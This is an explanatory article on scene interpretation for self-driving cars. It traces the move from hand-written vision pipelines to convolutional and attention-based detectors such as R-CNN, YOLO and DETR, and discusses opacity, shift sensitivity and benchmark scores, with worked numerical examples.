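# Scene interpretation with end-to-end convolutional networks: detection, segmentation, tracking and their opacity

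## What scene interpretation is, and how learned networks replaced hand-written stages

Scene interpretation means computing from camera images what objects are in a scene, where they are and how they move. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems, delivery robots and drones depend on it. The result includes both geometry (positions, shapes and distances) and semantics (what the objects are). Until the early 2010s, engineers built these systems as chains of separate stages. They designed each stage by hand for one job, and each passed a readable result to the next. Neural networks have since taken over most of the work. These are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure fits to example images. Convolutional networks, whose layers slide small learned filters over the image, have the longest record in vision.

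Learned networks replaced hand-written stages because they made fewer mistakes, but they also made it harder to find out why a system failed. If a 2013 car failed to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer could check the measured distance, the pedestrian classifier's score and the estimated walking speed, and could often trace the fault to one stage. Reading all the weights of a trained network does not explain such a failure. Philosophers of science call this opacity. Driving has the best documentation of both opaque systems and their accidents.

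### What a street image has to yield

Take one frame from a camera behind a windscreen. A van stands at the right-hand kerb, a cyclist rides ahead of it, a woman half hidden by the van is stepping into the road, and a car approaches from perhaps 60 metres away. In the computer's memory the frame is a grid of several hundred thousand brightness values. The software that plans the car's path needs something else:

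- a box around each object, with a class name and a confidence score (object detection);
- a class for every pixel, such as road, pavement, vehicle or person (semantic segmentation);
- a distance for every pixel, or at least for every object (depth estimation);
- an identity that persists over time, so that the cyclist in this frame counts as the cyclist of the last one and therefore has a speed (tracking).

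In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) give a similar list for robots in general. They add that robots act physically on such outputs, so a wrong one can hurt somebody.

How much of the list a machine needs depends on where it works. Garg, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Semantics for Robotic Mapping, Perception and Interaction*, observed that most mobile robots and drones then in use relied on geometric maps and made little use of explicit meaning. Geometric maps are enough in a warehouse, where the rule is to avoid whatever takes up space. They are not enough on a street, where a litter bin and a small child at the kerb may be the same size but call for different caution. Semantic segmentation alone is not enough either, because it labels by class and not by individual, as Garg and colleagues note. Two overlapping cyclists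 become one region marked "cyclist". Geometry and semantics are also more useful together. A car is about 1.8 metres wide, so something that looks like a car but fills only 20 pixels must be far away.

The usual measure of how well a computed box matches the correct one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box around the woman is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to one side. The shared area is 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels. The area covered is 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many benchmarks accept anything above 0.5, so this box would pass. The same 20-pixel error on a distant pedestrian whose box measures 40 × 80 gives 1,600 / 4,800 = 0.33, which would count as a miss. IoU therefore measures error relative to the object's size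 in the image, and neither figure converts directly into metres on the road.

### The hand-written chain

In August 2013 a Mercedes-Benz S-Class that its engineers called Bertha drove itself about 100 kilometres from Mannheim to Pforzheim, through Heidelberg, many roundabouts and some narrow villages. *Making Bertha See* (Franke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) describes the car's vision system stage by stage, which makes the system a good example of the older approach at its best. The car also used radar and accurate digital maps, as *Making Bertha Drive* (Ziegler, Dang and colleagues) explains.

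The chain began with stereo matching. Two cameras 35 centimetres apart recorded the road, and an algorithm searched for the same point in both pictures. A near point shifts more between the pictures than a far one. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the focal length $f$ pixels and the spacing of the cameras $B$, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Bertha's images were 1,024 pixels wide and covered 45 degrees, which puts $f$ at about 1,240 pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by about 43 pixels, one at 75 metres by just under 6, and one at 200 metres by just over 2. At 200 metres, an error of a tenth of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 9 metres. The matcher produced roughly 400,000 distances per frame, 25 times a second. An engineer could colour near points red and far points green to see where the matching had gone wrong.

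A second stage condensed the distances into about 300 thin upright rectangles, which the team called Stixels, and treated any ground without a Stixel as free. A third estimated the motion of each Stixel with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that an obstacle is now 12.0 metres ahead, with an error variance of 0.25 square metres, and the cameras measure 12.6 metres, with a variance of 0.75. The filter moves its estimate 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, of the way towards the measurement, to 12.15 metres. The system then grouped neighbouring Stixels into one object if they moved together and met certain constraints on position and shape.

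The stages described so far detected obstacles but did not classify them. Franke and colleagues added a separate recogniser for pedestrians within 40 metres. It used the estimated road surface to rule out windows of the image where no pedestrian could stand, and described each remaining window by hand-designed features. The best known of these is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). The program computes the strength and direction of the change in brightness at each pixel, then adds up the strengths by direction within each small cell of the image. These totals capture outlines and vary little with overall lighting. A linear classifier multiplies each total by a weight, sums the products and compares the result with a threshold. Non-maximum suppression then merged multiple detections of the same person, and a second Kalman filter tracked each pedestrian as a point on the ground, estimating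 its position and velocity both sideways and ahead.

A single rigid template copes badly with bodies that bend. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, explain the most successful remedy of the period. Their detector has a coarse "root" filter for the whole object and several finer filters for parts, joined to the root by what amount to springs. The score of an arrangement is

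$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} F_i \cdot \phi(p_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i,\, dy_i,\, dx_i^2,\, dy_i^2) \;+\; b,$$

where $\phi(p_i)$ stands for the HOG features at position $p_i$, $F_i$ for the filter placed there, $dx_i$ and $dy_i$ for the part's offset from the root, and $b$ for a constant. The four coefficients in $d_i$ fix where each spring rests and how stiff it is. With a stiffness of 0.1 in both directions, a head found 3 cells to the side of its resting place and 4 cells above it costs 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 points. For every root position the program finds the best placement of the parts, and it reports the positions whose totals are local peaks above a threshold. An engineer can display the response of the "head" filter or the "right shoulder" filter over the whole image, and Felzenszwalb and colleagues do so.

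Those part names, such as "head", are human interpretations of what the filters came to match. The training images were marked only with boxes around whole people, and the fitting procedure chose the parts. Bertha's pedestrian classifier also learned its weights from a public collection of labelled examples. "Hand-written" therefore refers to the features, the order of the stages and the results that passed between them, while some of the numbers in these systems were learned from data.

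The arrangement did let the team ask questions that had definite answers. If Bertha had missed a pedestrian, they could have checked whether the stereo matcher had measured the right distance, whether the road estimate had excluded the window, how far the classifier's total fell below the threshold, or whether non-maximum suppression had merged two people into one. Explaining why the total fell short would have been harder, because it was the sum of a great many weighted edge tallies.

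The separation of stages also limited performance, because a window that an early stage discarded never reached the classifier. If five stages each keep 98 per cent of pedestrians and their errors are independent, together they keep only about 90 per cent. Franke and colleagues recognised that a braking assistant may stay silent in doubtful cases because the driver is still there, whereas a self-driving car has to find nearly all obstacles and still raise almost no false alarms.

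### Convolution and attention

Placing a filter at every position of a grid and computing a weighted sum is what the part-based detector did with HOG features. A convolutional network does the same thing from the first pixel onwards, layer after layer. Here is a patch of grey values, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter of nine weights:

$$
\begin{bmatrix} 10 & 10 & 10 & 90 & 90\\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 90 & 90\\ 10 & 10 & 10 & 90 & 90 \end{bmatrix}
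\qquad
\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The filter first covers the three left-hand columns. Each weight is multiplied by the grey value beneath it, and the products are added. Every row gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the sum is 0. One column further right, every row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, and the sum is 240. The next step also gives 240. The output 0, 240, 240 is a small feature map, a grid recording how strongly one pattern is present at each place. Here the pattern is a vertical edge from dark to bright. An edge from bright to dark would give −240. Most networks then apply a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Some such rule is necessary because a stack of plain weighted sums is equivalent to one larger weighted sum.

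A real layer applies many filters at once, often 64 or more, and each filter covers all the feature maps of the layer below. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. This lets the filter detect the same pattern on the left or right of the image and keeps the number of weights small. Bertha's images had 1,024 × 440 pixels. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would need about 203 billion weights to turn one such image into one feature map of equal size, while the 3×3 filter needs nine.

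A filter with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the feature map, to 512 × 220 in Bertha's case. This saves computation and also widens the receptive field, the region of the image on which a single value depends. The receptive field also grows with each layer, because each value draws on neighbours that have their own overlapping windows. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, a value depends on 3×3 pixels after one layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three. If each layer has a stride of 2, the widths are 3, 7 and 15 pixels. Deep in a network the receptive field can cover a whole vehicle and the road around it, so a filter that sums over only nine neighbouring positions can respond to something as large as a bus.

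The older part-based detector can be written exactly as a convolutional network. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) mapped each step of the detector's computation to an equivalent network layer, then replaced its hand-designed HOG features with learned ones. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the new version clearly outperformed the HOG version. It also did slightly better than a comparable version of R-CNN, an early network-based detector, and ran about ten times faster. It kept the original model's root, parts and springs. The large gain came from replacing features that engineers had designed and could read with features chosen by training.

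Convolution gathers information from neighbours, while attention, the other operation common in current systems, gathers it from anywhere in the image. Each place in a feature map has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Multiplying another list, the query, with every key gives a relevance score for each place. The scores are turned into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

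With three places scoring 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first place contributes most to the average but the others still count. When the query is itself a learned list of numbers, training can shape it to find one object wherever that object appears, and many current detectors use a few hundred such queries on top of convolutional feature maps. Attention can require a lot of computation. If every place in a 128 × 55 map attends to every other, the layer has to score nearly 50 million pairs.

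### How training sets the weights

Nobody chooses the weights of these filters. Training begins with random ones and improves them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels in the training set. A toy case shows the procedure. A "network" with one weight $w$ multiplies its input by $w$. The input is 2, the label 10, and $w$ starts at 3, so the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ changes, is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger $w$ would lower the loss. The rule is

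$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

and with a step size $\eta$ of 0.05 the weight moves to 3.8, the output to 7.6 and the loss to 5.76. Real training does this for millions of weights at once, on small batches of images, many thousands of times. The chain rule of calculus supplies the gradients, working back from the loss through each layer in turn.

For class labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct class is "pedestrian", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Boxes and distances have their own losses, and designers add all of these together using weights they choose. The losses are lower for correct answers on the training images, but they do not specify which visual cues the network should use. The cues it learns therefore depend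 heavily on what those images happen to contain.

The random starting weights also affect what a network learns. For an ordinary linear classifier of the kind in Bertha, the training problem is convex, so any sound procedure reaches the lowest value of the loss. Felzenszwalb and colleagues lost that guarantee when they let training choose the positions of the parts, and they warn that their method needs careful initialisation to avoid poor solutions. Deep networks also lack this guarantee, and two runs on the same images can end with quite different filters.

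### Three meanings of "end to end"

Because the chain rule applies to any sequence of differentiable steps, engineers can adjust every step using the error at the final output. They call this end-to-end training, but the term causes a good deal of confusion because the start and end points vary.

For a single task, "end-to-end" means that one network goes from pixels to the finished answer. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) is an early example. It joins three steps that earlier systems had tuned separately into one network that still outputs a set of boxes. The steps are learned features, a part-based detector with a root filter and nine parts for each view of an object, and the final merging of duplicates.

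A multi-task network produces several perception outputs. Its backbone, a shared stack of layers, computes feature maps once, and separate small networks called heads turn them into boxes, pixel classes and depth. Each output is still readable, but the outputs no longer fail independently. A weakness in the shared feature maps can affect both the box and the estimated distance of the same pedestrian, so an engineer who checks one against the other may wrongly trust them because they agree.

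In the most ambitious use, a network takes in images and outputs a steering angle or a planned path. Sünderhauf and colleagues simplify the contrast by writing that computer vision turns images into information and robotic vision turns images into actions. A network that goes from pixels to control need not produce any box or distance on the way, but some designers keep such intermediate outputs, partly so that people can inspect them. When a manufacturer calls a system "end to end", it is therefore useful to ask what its inputs and outputs are and whether people can read anything in between.

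### What opacity means

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret, or the person examining it may lack the training to read code. The system may also be opaque because of its scale and the way it works, since optimisation over very many variables does not proceed by steps that match human reasoning. Publishing a pedestrian detector's weights removes part of the secrecy, and hiring a specialist solves the lack of training, but neither removes the third source of opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, from the "standard" opacity of neural networks, which also affects experts.

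Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of the system and others as a matter of what humans are in a position to know. The second reading is the useful one for an inspector, because it raises the question of what exactly the inspector does not know.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* offers the most useful answer, distinguishing three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that a system can have any of these without the others.

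Under this scheme, a network with public weights is transparent in some respects and not others. Its code is short and each operation is simple, so its structure is open in the limited sense that a specialist can trace every value through every layer for a given image. In practice, only a computer can do this. One layer that applies 64 filters to 64 feature maps at Bertha's resolution takes about 16.6 billion multiplications, and a person who did one per second would need more than 500 years. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computational science, had suggested that a process becomes transparent in principle once someone slows it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that this would take too long in practice, and that a complete trace would still not reveal how the steps together produce the result or how much each contributed.

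The network therefore lacks functional transparency, but only for one of the two algorithms that Creel distinguishes in machine learning. Engineers fully know the algorithm that does the learning, which is the update rule above. The algorithm that results from it exists only as a mass of weights. Each of the four numbers in Bertha's pedestrian filter stood for a physical quantity, whereas a value in a deep feature map usually does not. Humphreys calls this representational opacity, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) connects it with a loss of control over outputs, since nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it is about.

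Run transparency depends on records that published weights do not include. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody could detect by reading the source code. In another, Google researchers generated images of what a network associated with "dumbbell" and found arms attached to the dumbbells. They suspected that the training pictures had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel says this discovery improved run transparency because it revealed a feature of the data. For a car, the equivalent records would be the camera frames, the state of the hardware, the exact version of the weights and the data used to train them.

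*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns the finished function, from learning opacity, which concerns the process that produced it. The paper attributes learning opacity to feedback, dependence on context and sensitivity to starting conditions, all familiar properties of complex natural systems. Someone who has the complete training set, the code and the update rule can rerun the training, but cannot work out in advance which filters will emerge.

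Hand-written systems can also be opaque. Creel discusses climate models to which modelers kept adding local fixes without theoretical motivation until no one could explain how the whole model worked. The same could well happen to a large body of driving software. Engineers can, with effort, tidy up such code, but a trained network has no underlying design to recover.

Humphreys and Creel disagree about whether this opacity matters. Humphreys argued in 2004 that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel accepts that a record of success counts for a lot, but holds that partial transparency, chosen to suit the purpose, helps people find faults they would otherwise miss. Creel's position looks stronger for road vehicles. Trial and error works well for everyday situations, but even a large fleet may collect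 few examples of a child running out from behind a van at dusk, and some of those may be accidents.

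## Detecting objects: from feature maps to labelled boxes

A detector has to turn feature maps into a list of labelled boxes. This is difficult because a network's output has a fixed size, while a street may contain no pedestrians or thirty, and because several neighbouring places in a feature map usually respond to the same person. The first successful network-based detectors handled both problems with hand-written steps before and after the network. Later designs replaced those steps with learned ones, one at a time, and each change removed something an engineer could read or adjust.

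### How researchers score a detector

The standard score is average precision (AP). To compute it for one class, researchers pool a detector's predictions from all the test images and sort them by confidence. A prediction is correct if its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a set threshold and no higher-ranked prediction already matches that object. Any other prediction is a false alarm, including a second box on the same object. At each point in the list, precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

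Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which adds zero, so the AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, usually written as 69.

Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes. PASCAL VOC uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO, a larger benchmark with 80 classes of countable objects, averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and calls the result AP, so a COCO score of 50 is much harder to reach than a VOC score of 50. The strict thresholds also make the score very sensitive to position. In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) moved a model's predicted boxes by one pixel, a shift that would rarely matter in driving,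 and the model's mAP fell by 8.4 per cent overall and by 23.1 per cent for small objects.

### Region proposals: R-CNN and its successors

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which puts a convolutional network in the middle of an otherwise traditional chain. First, selective search, an ordinary image-processing program, groups similar neighbouring pixels and proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, whatever its shape, and the network turns it into 4,096 numbers. A separate linear classifier for each class converts these numbers into a score. A further step adjusts the edges of the box, and non-maximum suppression deletes duplicate boxes.

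On the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC, this chain scored 53.7 mAP, against 33.4 for the part-based detector with its HOG features. Some of the remaining hand-made choices strongly affected the score. To train the classifier for cars, for example, the team had to decide how far a region could overlap a car and still count as "not a car". An IoU limit of 0.3 worked best. mAP fell by 5 points when the limit was raised to 0.5 and by 4 when it was lowered to 0. By comparison, the box-adjustment step added only 3.5 points.

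R-CNN was also slow. Computing proposals and features took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor, mostly because the network ran separately on every region. Fast R-CNN runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and cuts the part belonging to each proposal out of the shared feature map. Faster R-CNN replaces selective search with a small head that slides over the same feature map. At each position, the head starts from several anchors, which are template boxes of fixed sizes and shapes. For each anchor, it outputs a score for containing any object and four corrections to the anchor's position and size. According to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, this brought proposal generation into the network and let engineers train it together with the rest.

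Selective search was easier to inspect than a learned proposal head. If it never proposed the region around a pedestrian, anyone could step through its written procedure to find out why, whereas a learned head's reason for missing the same pedestrian lies in its weights. Researchers still designed the anchors by hand, along with the rule that assigned each real object to particular anchors during training.

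### YOLO: one pass and 1,470 numbers

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, removed the proposal stage altogether. Their network, YOLO, takes an image of 448 × 448 pixels and outputs a block of 7 × 7 × 30 numbers. The 7 × 7 part is a grid laid over the image, with cells 64 pixels square. The cell that contains the centre of an object has to report that object, and its 30 numbers consist of:

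- two candidate boxes of five numbers each, namely the two coordinates of the centre, the width, the height and a confidence;
- twenty class probabilities, one for each class in PASCAL VOC, which both boxes share.

Training pushes the confidence towards the IoU between the candidate box and the true one, or towards zero if the cell contains no object. The final score is the confidence multiplied by the class probability. A box with a confidence of 0.8 in a cell with a probability of 0.9 for "person" scores 0.72. Each image yields 98 boxes, compared with about 2,000 from selective search in R-CNN.

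Some failures follow directly from this layout. If a pedestrian and a parked bicycle have their centres in the same cell, the network cannot label one "person" and the other "bicycle", because the cell has only one set of class probabilities. Three people with their centres in one cell can get at most two boxes. Redmon and colleagues report trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. An inspector can predict these errors from the output format alone, which is rarely possible with a learned system.

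YOLO processed 45 images a second and scored 63.4 on VOC 2007. It mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN did. YOLO's designers attribute this to its use of the whole image rather than a cropped region. However, its boxes were less exact, and poor placement was its main source of error.

In outline, a detector's loss adds a class term and a weighted box term:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{box}},$$

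where $\lambda$ sets how much a misplaced box matters compared with a wrong label. YOLO builds both terms, and a third for confidence, from squared errors. It multiplies box errors by 5 and the confidence errors of empty cells by 0.5. Without the second factor, the empty cells would dominate, since an image with three objects leaves at least 46 of the 49 cells empty.

YOLO also compares the square roots of widths and heights, because a given error matters more on a small box. If a predicted box is too wide by one hundredth of the image width, about 4.5 pixels, the squared difference of the roots is about 14 times as large when the true width is 0.04 of the image as when it is 0.64. Redmon and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem. They also acknowledge that squared error, which the network learns to reduce, is not a very good match for average precision, which researchers use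 to judge it.

### Non-maximum suppression and the second pedestrian

All these detectors can output several boxes for one person. YOLO depends less than R-CNN on non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove the duplicates, but still gains 2 to 3 points from it. NMS usually handles each class separately. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

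Suppose two people walk side by side. Each fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the second stands 25 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so their IoU is 0.6. The detector finds both people but also puts a duplicate box on the first person, 30 pixels too far to the left.

| Box | Score | IoU with box A |
|---|---|---|
| A: first pedestrian | 0.95 | – |
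| B: second pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C: duplicate of the first pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure keeps A and deletes B and C, so it loses a real pedestrian whom the network had detected with a score of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, all three boxes survive, and the car's software receives three boxes for two pedestrians. A threshold of 0.57 is worse than either, because it deletes the real person and keeps the duplicate. No threshold works here, because the rule uses only scores and overlaps, and the second pedestrian's box overlaps A more than the duplicate does.

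The mistake is at least easy to explain. An engineer can log that box B was deleted because its IoU with box A was 0.60, then raise the threshold without retraining and know exactly which boxes will be restored.

### DETR: matching in place of suppression

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. A convolutional backbone first reduces the image to feature maps with 1/32 of its width and height. The encoder, a stack of attention layers, then combines information from all positions in these maps. In the decoder, a second stack of attention layers, 100 learned queries gather information from the maps and from one another. A small head turns each query into a box and a class, so DETR always outputs 100 predictions, most of which have the class "no object".

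The important change is in training. For each image, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost of pairing object $i$, which has class $c_i$ and box $b_i$, with query $j$ is

$$-\hat p_j(c_i) + L_{\text{box}}(b_i, \hat b_j),$$

where $\hat p_j(c_i)$ is the probability that query $j$ gives to the correct class and $\hat b_j$ is its box. Say query 1 would cost 0.2 on the left pedestrian and 0.3 on the right one, and query 2 would cost 0.4 and 0.9. Query 1 is the better candidate for both people. If it takes the left one, the total is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If it takes the right one, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the algorithm chooses that pairing. The other 98 queries have "no object" as their correct answer.

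The loss then adds up, over all 100 queries, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, plus a box term for the queries that have a real object:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{100} \left[-\log \hat p_j(\text{correct class}) + L_{\text{box}} \;\text{if query } j \text{ has an object}\right].$$

The box term combines the plain difference between the coordinates with an overlap measure that does not depend on box size. Removing the overlap measure lowered AP by 4.8 points, while removing the coordinate difference lowered it by only 0.7.

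This loss discourages duplicates. Suppose a third query also places a good box on the left pedestrian and gives "person" a probability of 0.9. Its correct label is "no object", which can have a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.30. DETR divides this loss by ten because empty queries are common. Boxes on two real pedestrians with an IoU of 0.6 incur no such penalty, since each pedestrian has a separate query. The decoder can learn to distinguish duplicates from overlapping objects because the queries exchange information through attention.

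Carion and colleagues checked this by running NMS on the output of each decoder layer. After the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged any information about the image, NMS raised AP by removing duplicates. After the last layers, it lowered AP slightly because it deleted correct detections, as with box B above.

DETR removes the overlap threshold, a control that a person could read and set. If it misses one of two close pedestrians, its engineers have no threshold to raise and no record of which box suppressed which. The distinction between a duplicate and a neighbour now depends on the attention weights, and changing it requires retraining with different images or a different loss. Engineers can still set the confidence below which the car ignores a box, and the number of queries, which limits how many objects the detector can report. The change seems good for accuracy, since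 no threshold could solve the example of the two pedestrians, but it leaves an investigator with less to examine.

On COCO, DETR scored 42.0 overall, matching a carefully tuned Faster R-CNN of the same size. DETR did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) but worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6), which matters for driving because distant pedestrians appear small. Its strength on large objects probably comes from attention across the whole image, since removing the encoder lowered its score by 6.0 points on large objects and 3.9 overall.

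For scoring, wherever a query's most likely class was "no object", the team substituted the second most likely class, which raised average precision (AP) by 2 points. These low-confidence guesses improve AP because a few of them are right, but a car that braked for them would be undriveable.

### When the image moves by one pixel

Moving or resizing a photograph by one pixel can change the class an image classifier predicts, even though a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere. This is relevant to detection because a detector's backbone is usually the same kind of network, and when a pedestrian moves one pixel to the right, the box should too. Azulay and Weiss (2018) measured the effect on classifiers in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* In the later version of the study, they took 1,000 photographs and six networks, moved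 or resized each picture by one pixel, and counted how often the most likely class changed. With pictures cropped as in training, it changed in roughly 5 to 14 per cent of cases. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the figure approached 30 per cent for some networks. They did not search for harmful shifts, and a person could not see the difference between the two images.

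Layers with a stride above 1 cause this because they skip positions. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each window. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value of each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place changes the pairs, and the result becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The pattern disappears even though only the input's position has changed. A network repeats such steps many times. One of the tested networks shrinks the image by a total factor of 60, so its architecture guarantees identical treatment for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

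Zhang proposed blurring before skipping, a standard remedy in signal processing. In the example, blurring turns the two results into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. In ResNet50, a widely used backbone, blurring raised the share of images that kept the same predicted class under random shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was unexpected because blurring discards detail.

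Azulay and Weiss then tested the blurred networks with their own method and found the problem only partly fixed. For shrunken pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class about 15 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the rule that zeroes low values, which can undo the benefit of the blur. In their example, one blurred and sampled signal is 0, 4, 4, 0 and its shifted version is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8. If the next layer zeroes everything below 5, the first signal becomes all zeros, while the second keeps its 6.

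Training the networks on randomly shifted images helped mainly with images that resembled the training set. A network that skipped no positions was perfectly stable, but this was practical only for very small images. The 2020 paper *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* reports that a network can be perfectly stable without blurring if it chooses adaptively which positions to keep. Unlike shifts in real camera images, the shifts in its tests were circular, so pixels that left one edge reappeared at the other.

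Detectors have the same weakness. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, moved COCO images by at most one pixel and compared the best and worst results obtainable by choosing a shift for each image. The gap was 5.1 to 8.1 points of AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, about as large as the differences between the three detectors they tested. Blurring reduced it by about 30 per cent. These figures are bounds because they picked the extremes image by image, and an ordinary drive would not produce the worst case in every frame. The strictness of AP that Borji measured may account for part of the gap, especially for small objects, but not all of it, since in one of Manfredi and Wang's examples the label of an animal changed from elephant to cow.

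Replacing convolution with attention does not solve the problem. A vision transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, first cuts the image into square patches, and a shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) describe such networks as more sensitive to small shifts than ordinary convolutional ones. With their redesigned version, the classification stayed the same for about 99 per cent of images under whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, compared with between 82 and 91 per cent for the two unmodified models they started from. The redesign needs more computation, and they tested it on classification, so its value for detectors is still unknown.

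In a moving car, this makes detections flicker. The camera never delivers the same picture twice, so a pedestrian whose score is near the confidence threshold can be missed in one frame and detected in the next. A tracker can often bridge a gap of one frame. Anyone who reruns a single recorded image after an accident should also test it shifted by a pixel or two before drawing conclusions.

### Detectors in late 2026

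DETR's main practical fault was slow training, which its successors addressed first. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, reports that Deformable DETR made training roughly ten times faster by letting each query attend to a few sampled points instead of the whole feature map. RT-DETR (2024) reorganised the encoder to make the method fast enough for live video. D-FINE refines a probability distribution for the position of each box edge instead of predicting fixed coordinates, as earlier detectors did.

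*RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, November 2025) presented the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO. Its backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of images. During training, the team randomly varied the image resolution, the patch size and the number of layers and queries, so that users can later choose a faster or more accurate configuration without retraining.

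Researchers have also continued to develop mainly convolutional detectors. Jocher and colleagues published YOLO26 in June 2026, with versions that score from 40.9 to 57.5 AP. Robinson and colleagues made the measurements in the table's first five rows, and Jocher and colleagues made those in the last, all on the same type of graphics processor.

| Detector | Backbone | Duplicate removal | COCO AP | Milliseconds per image |
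|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, medium | convolution | NMS | 47.3 | 5.4 |
| RT-DETR, small backbone | convolution | one-to-one matching | 49.0 | 4.4 |
| D-FINE, medium | convolution | one-to-one matching | 55.0 | 5.4 |
| RF-DETR, medium | attention | one-to-one matching | 54.7 | 4.4 |
| RF-DETR, largest listed | attention | one-to-one matching | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| YOLO26, largest | mainly convolution | one-to-one matching, NMS optional | 57.5 | 11.8 |

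These numbers do not show that attention beats convolution. The medium-sized D-FINE and RF-DETR models score almost the same, although D-FINE has a convolutional backbone. Part of RF-DETR's success also comes from pretraining. Replacing one attention-based backbone with another, DINOv2, raised AP by about 2 points.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that earlier detectors were over-tuned to COCO. Researchers commonly choose their settings using the same COCO validation images they use to report scores, so the settings can come to suit those images. To test this, they trained and scored detectors on RF100-VL, a set of 100 very different image collections. Going from the smallest YOLOv8 to the medium one gains 12.1 points on COCO but only 1.5 on RF100-VL. The same step for RF-DETR gains 6.7 points on COCO and 3.9 on RF100-VL. Every detector gains less on RF100-VL, so it may simply separate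 models less sharply, but the gains shrink most for the YOLO models.

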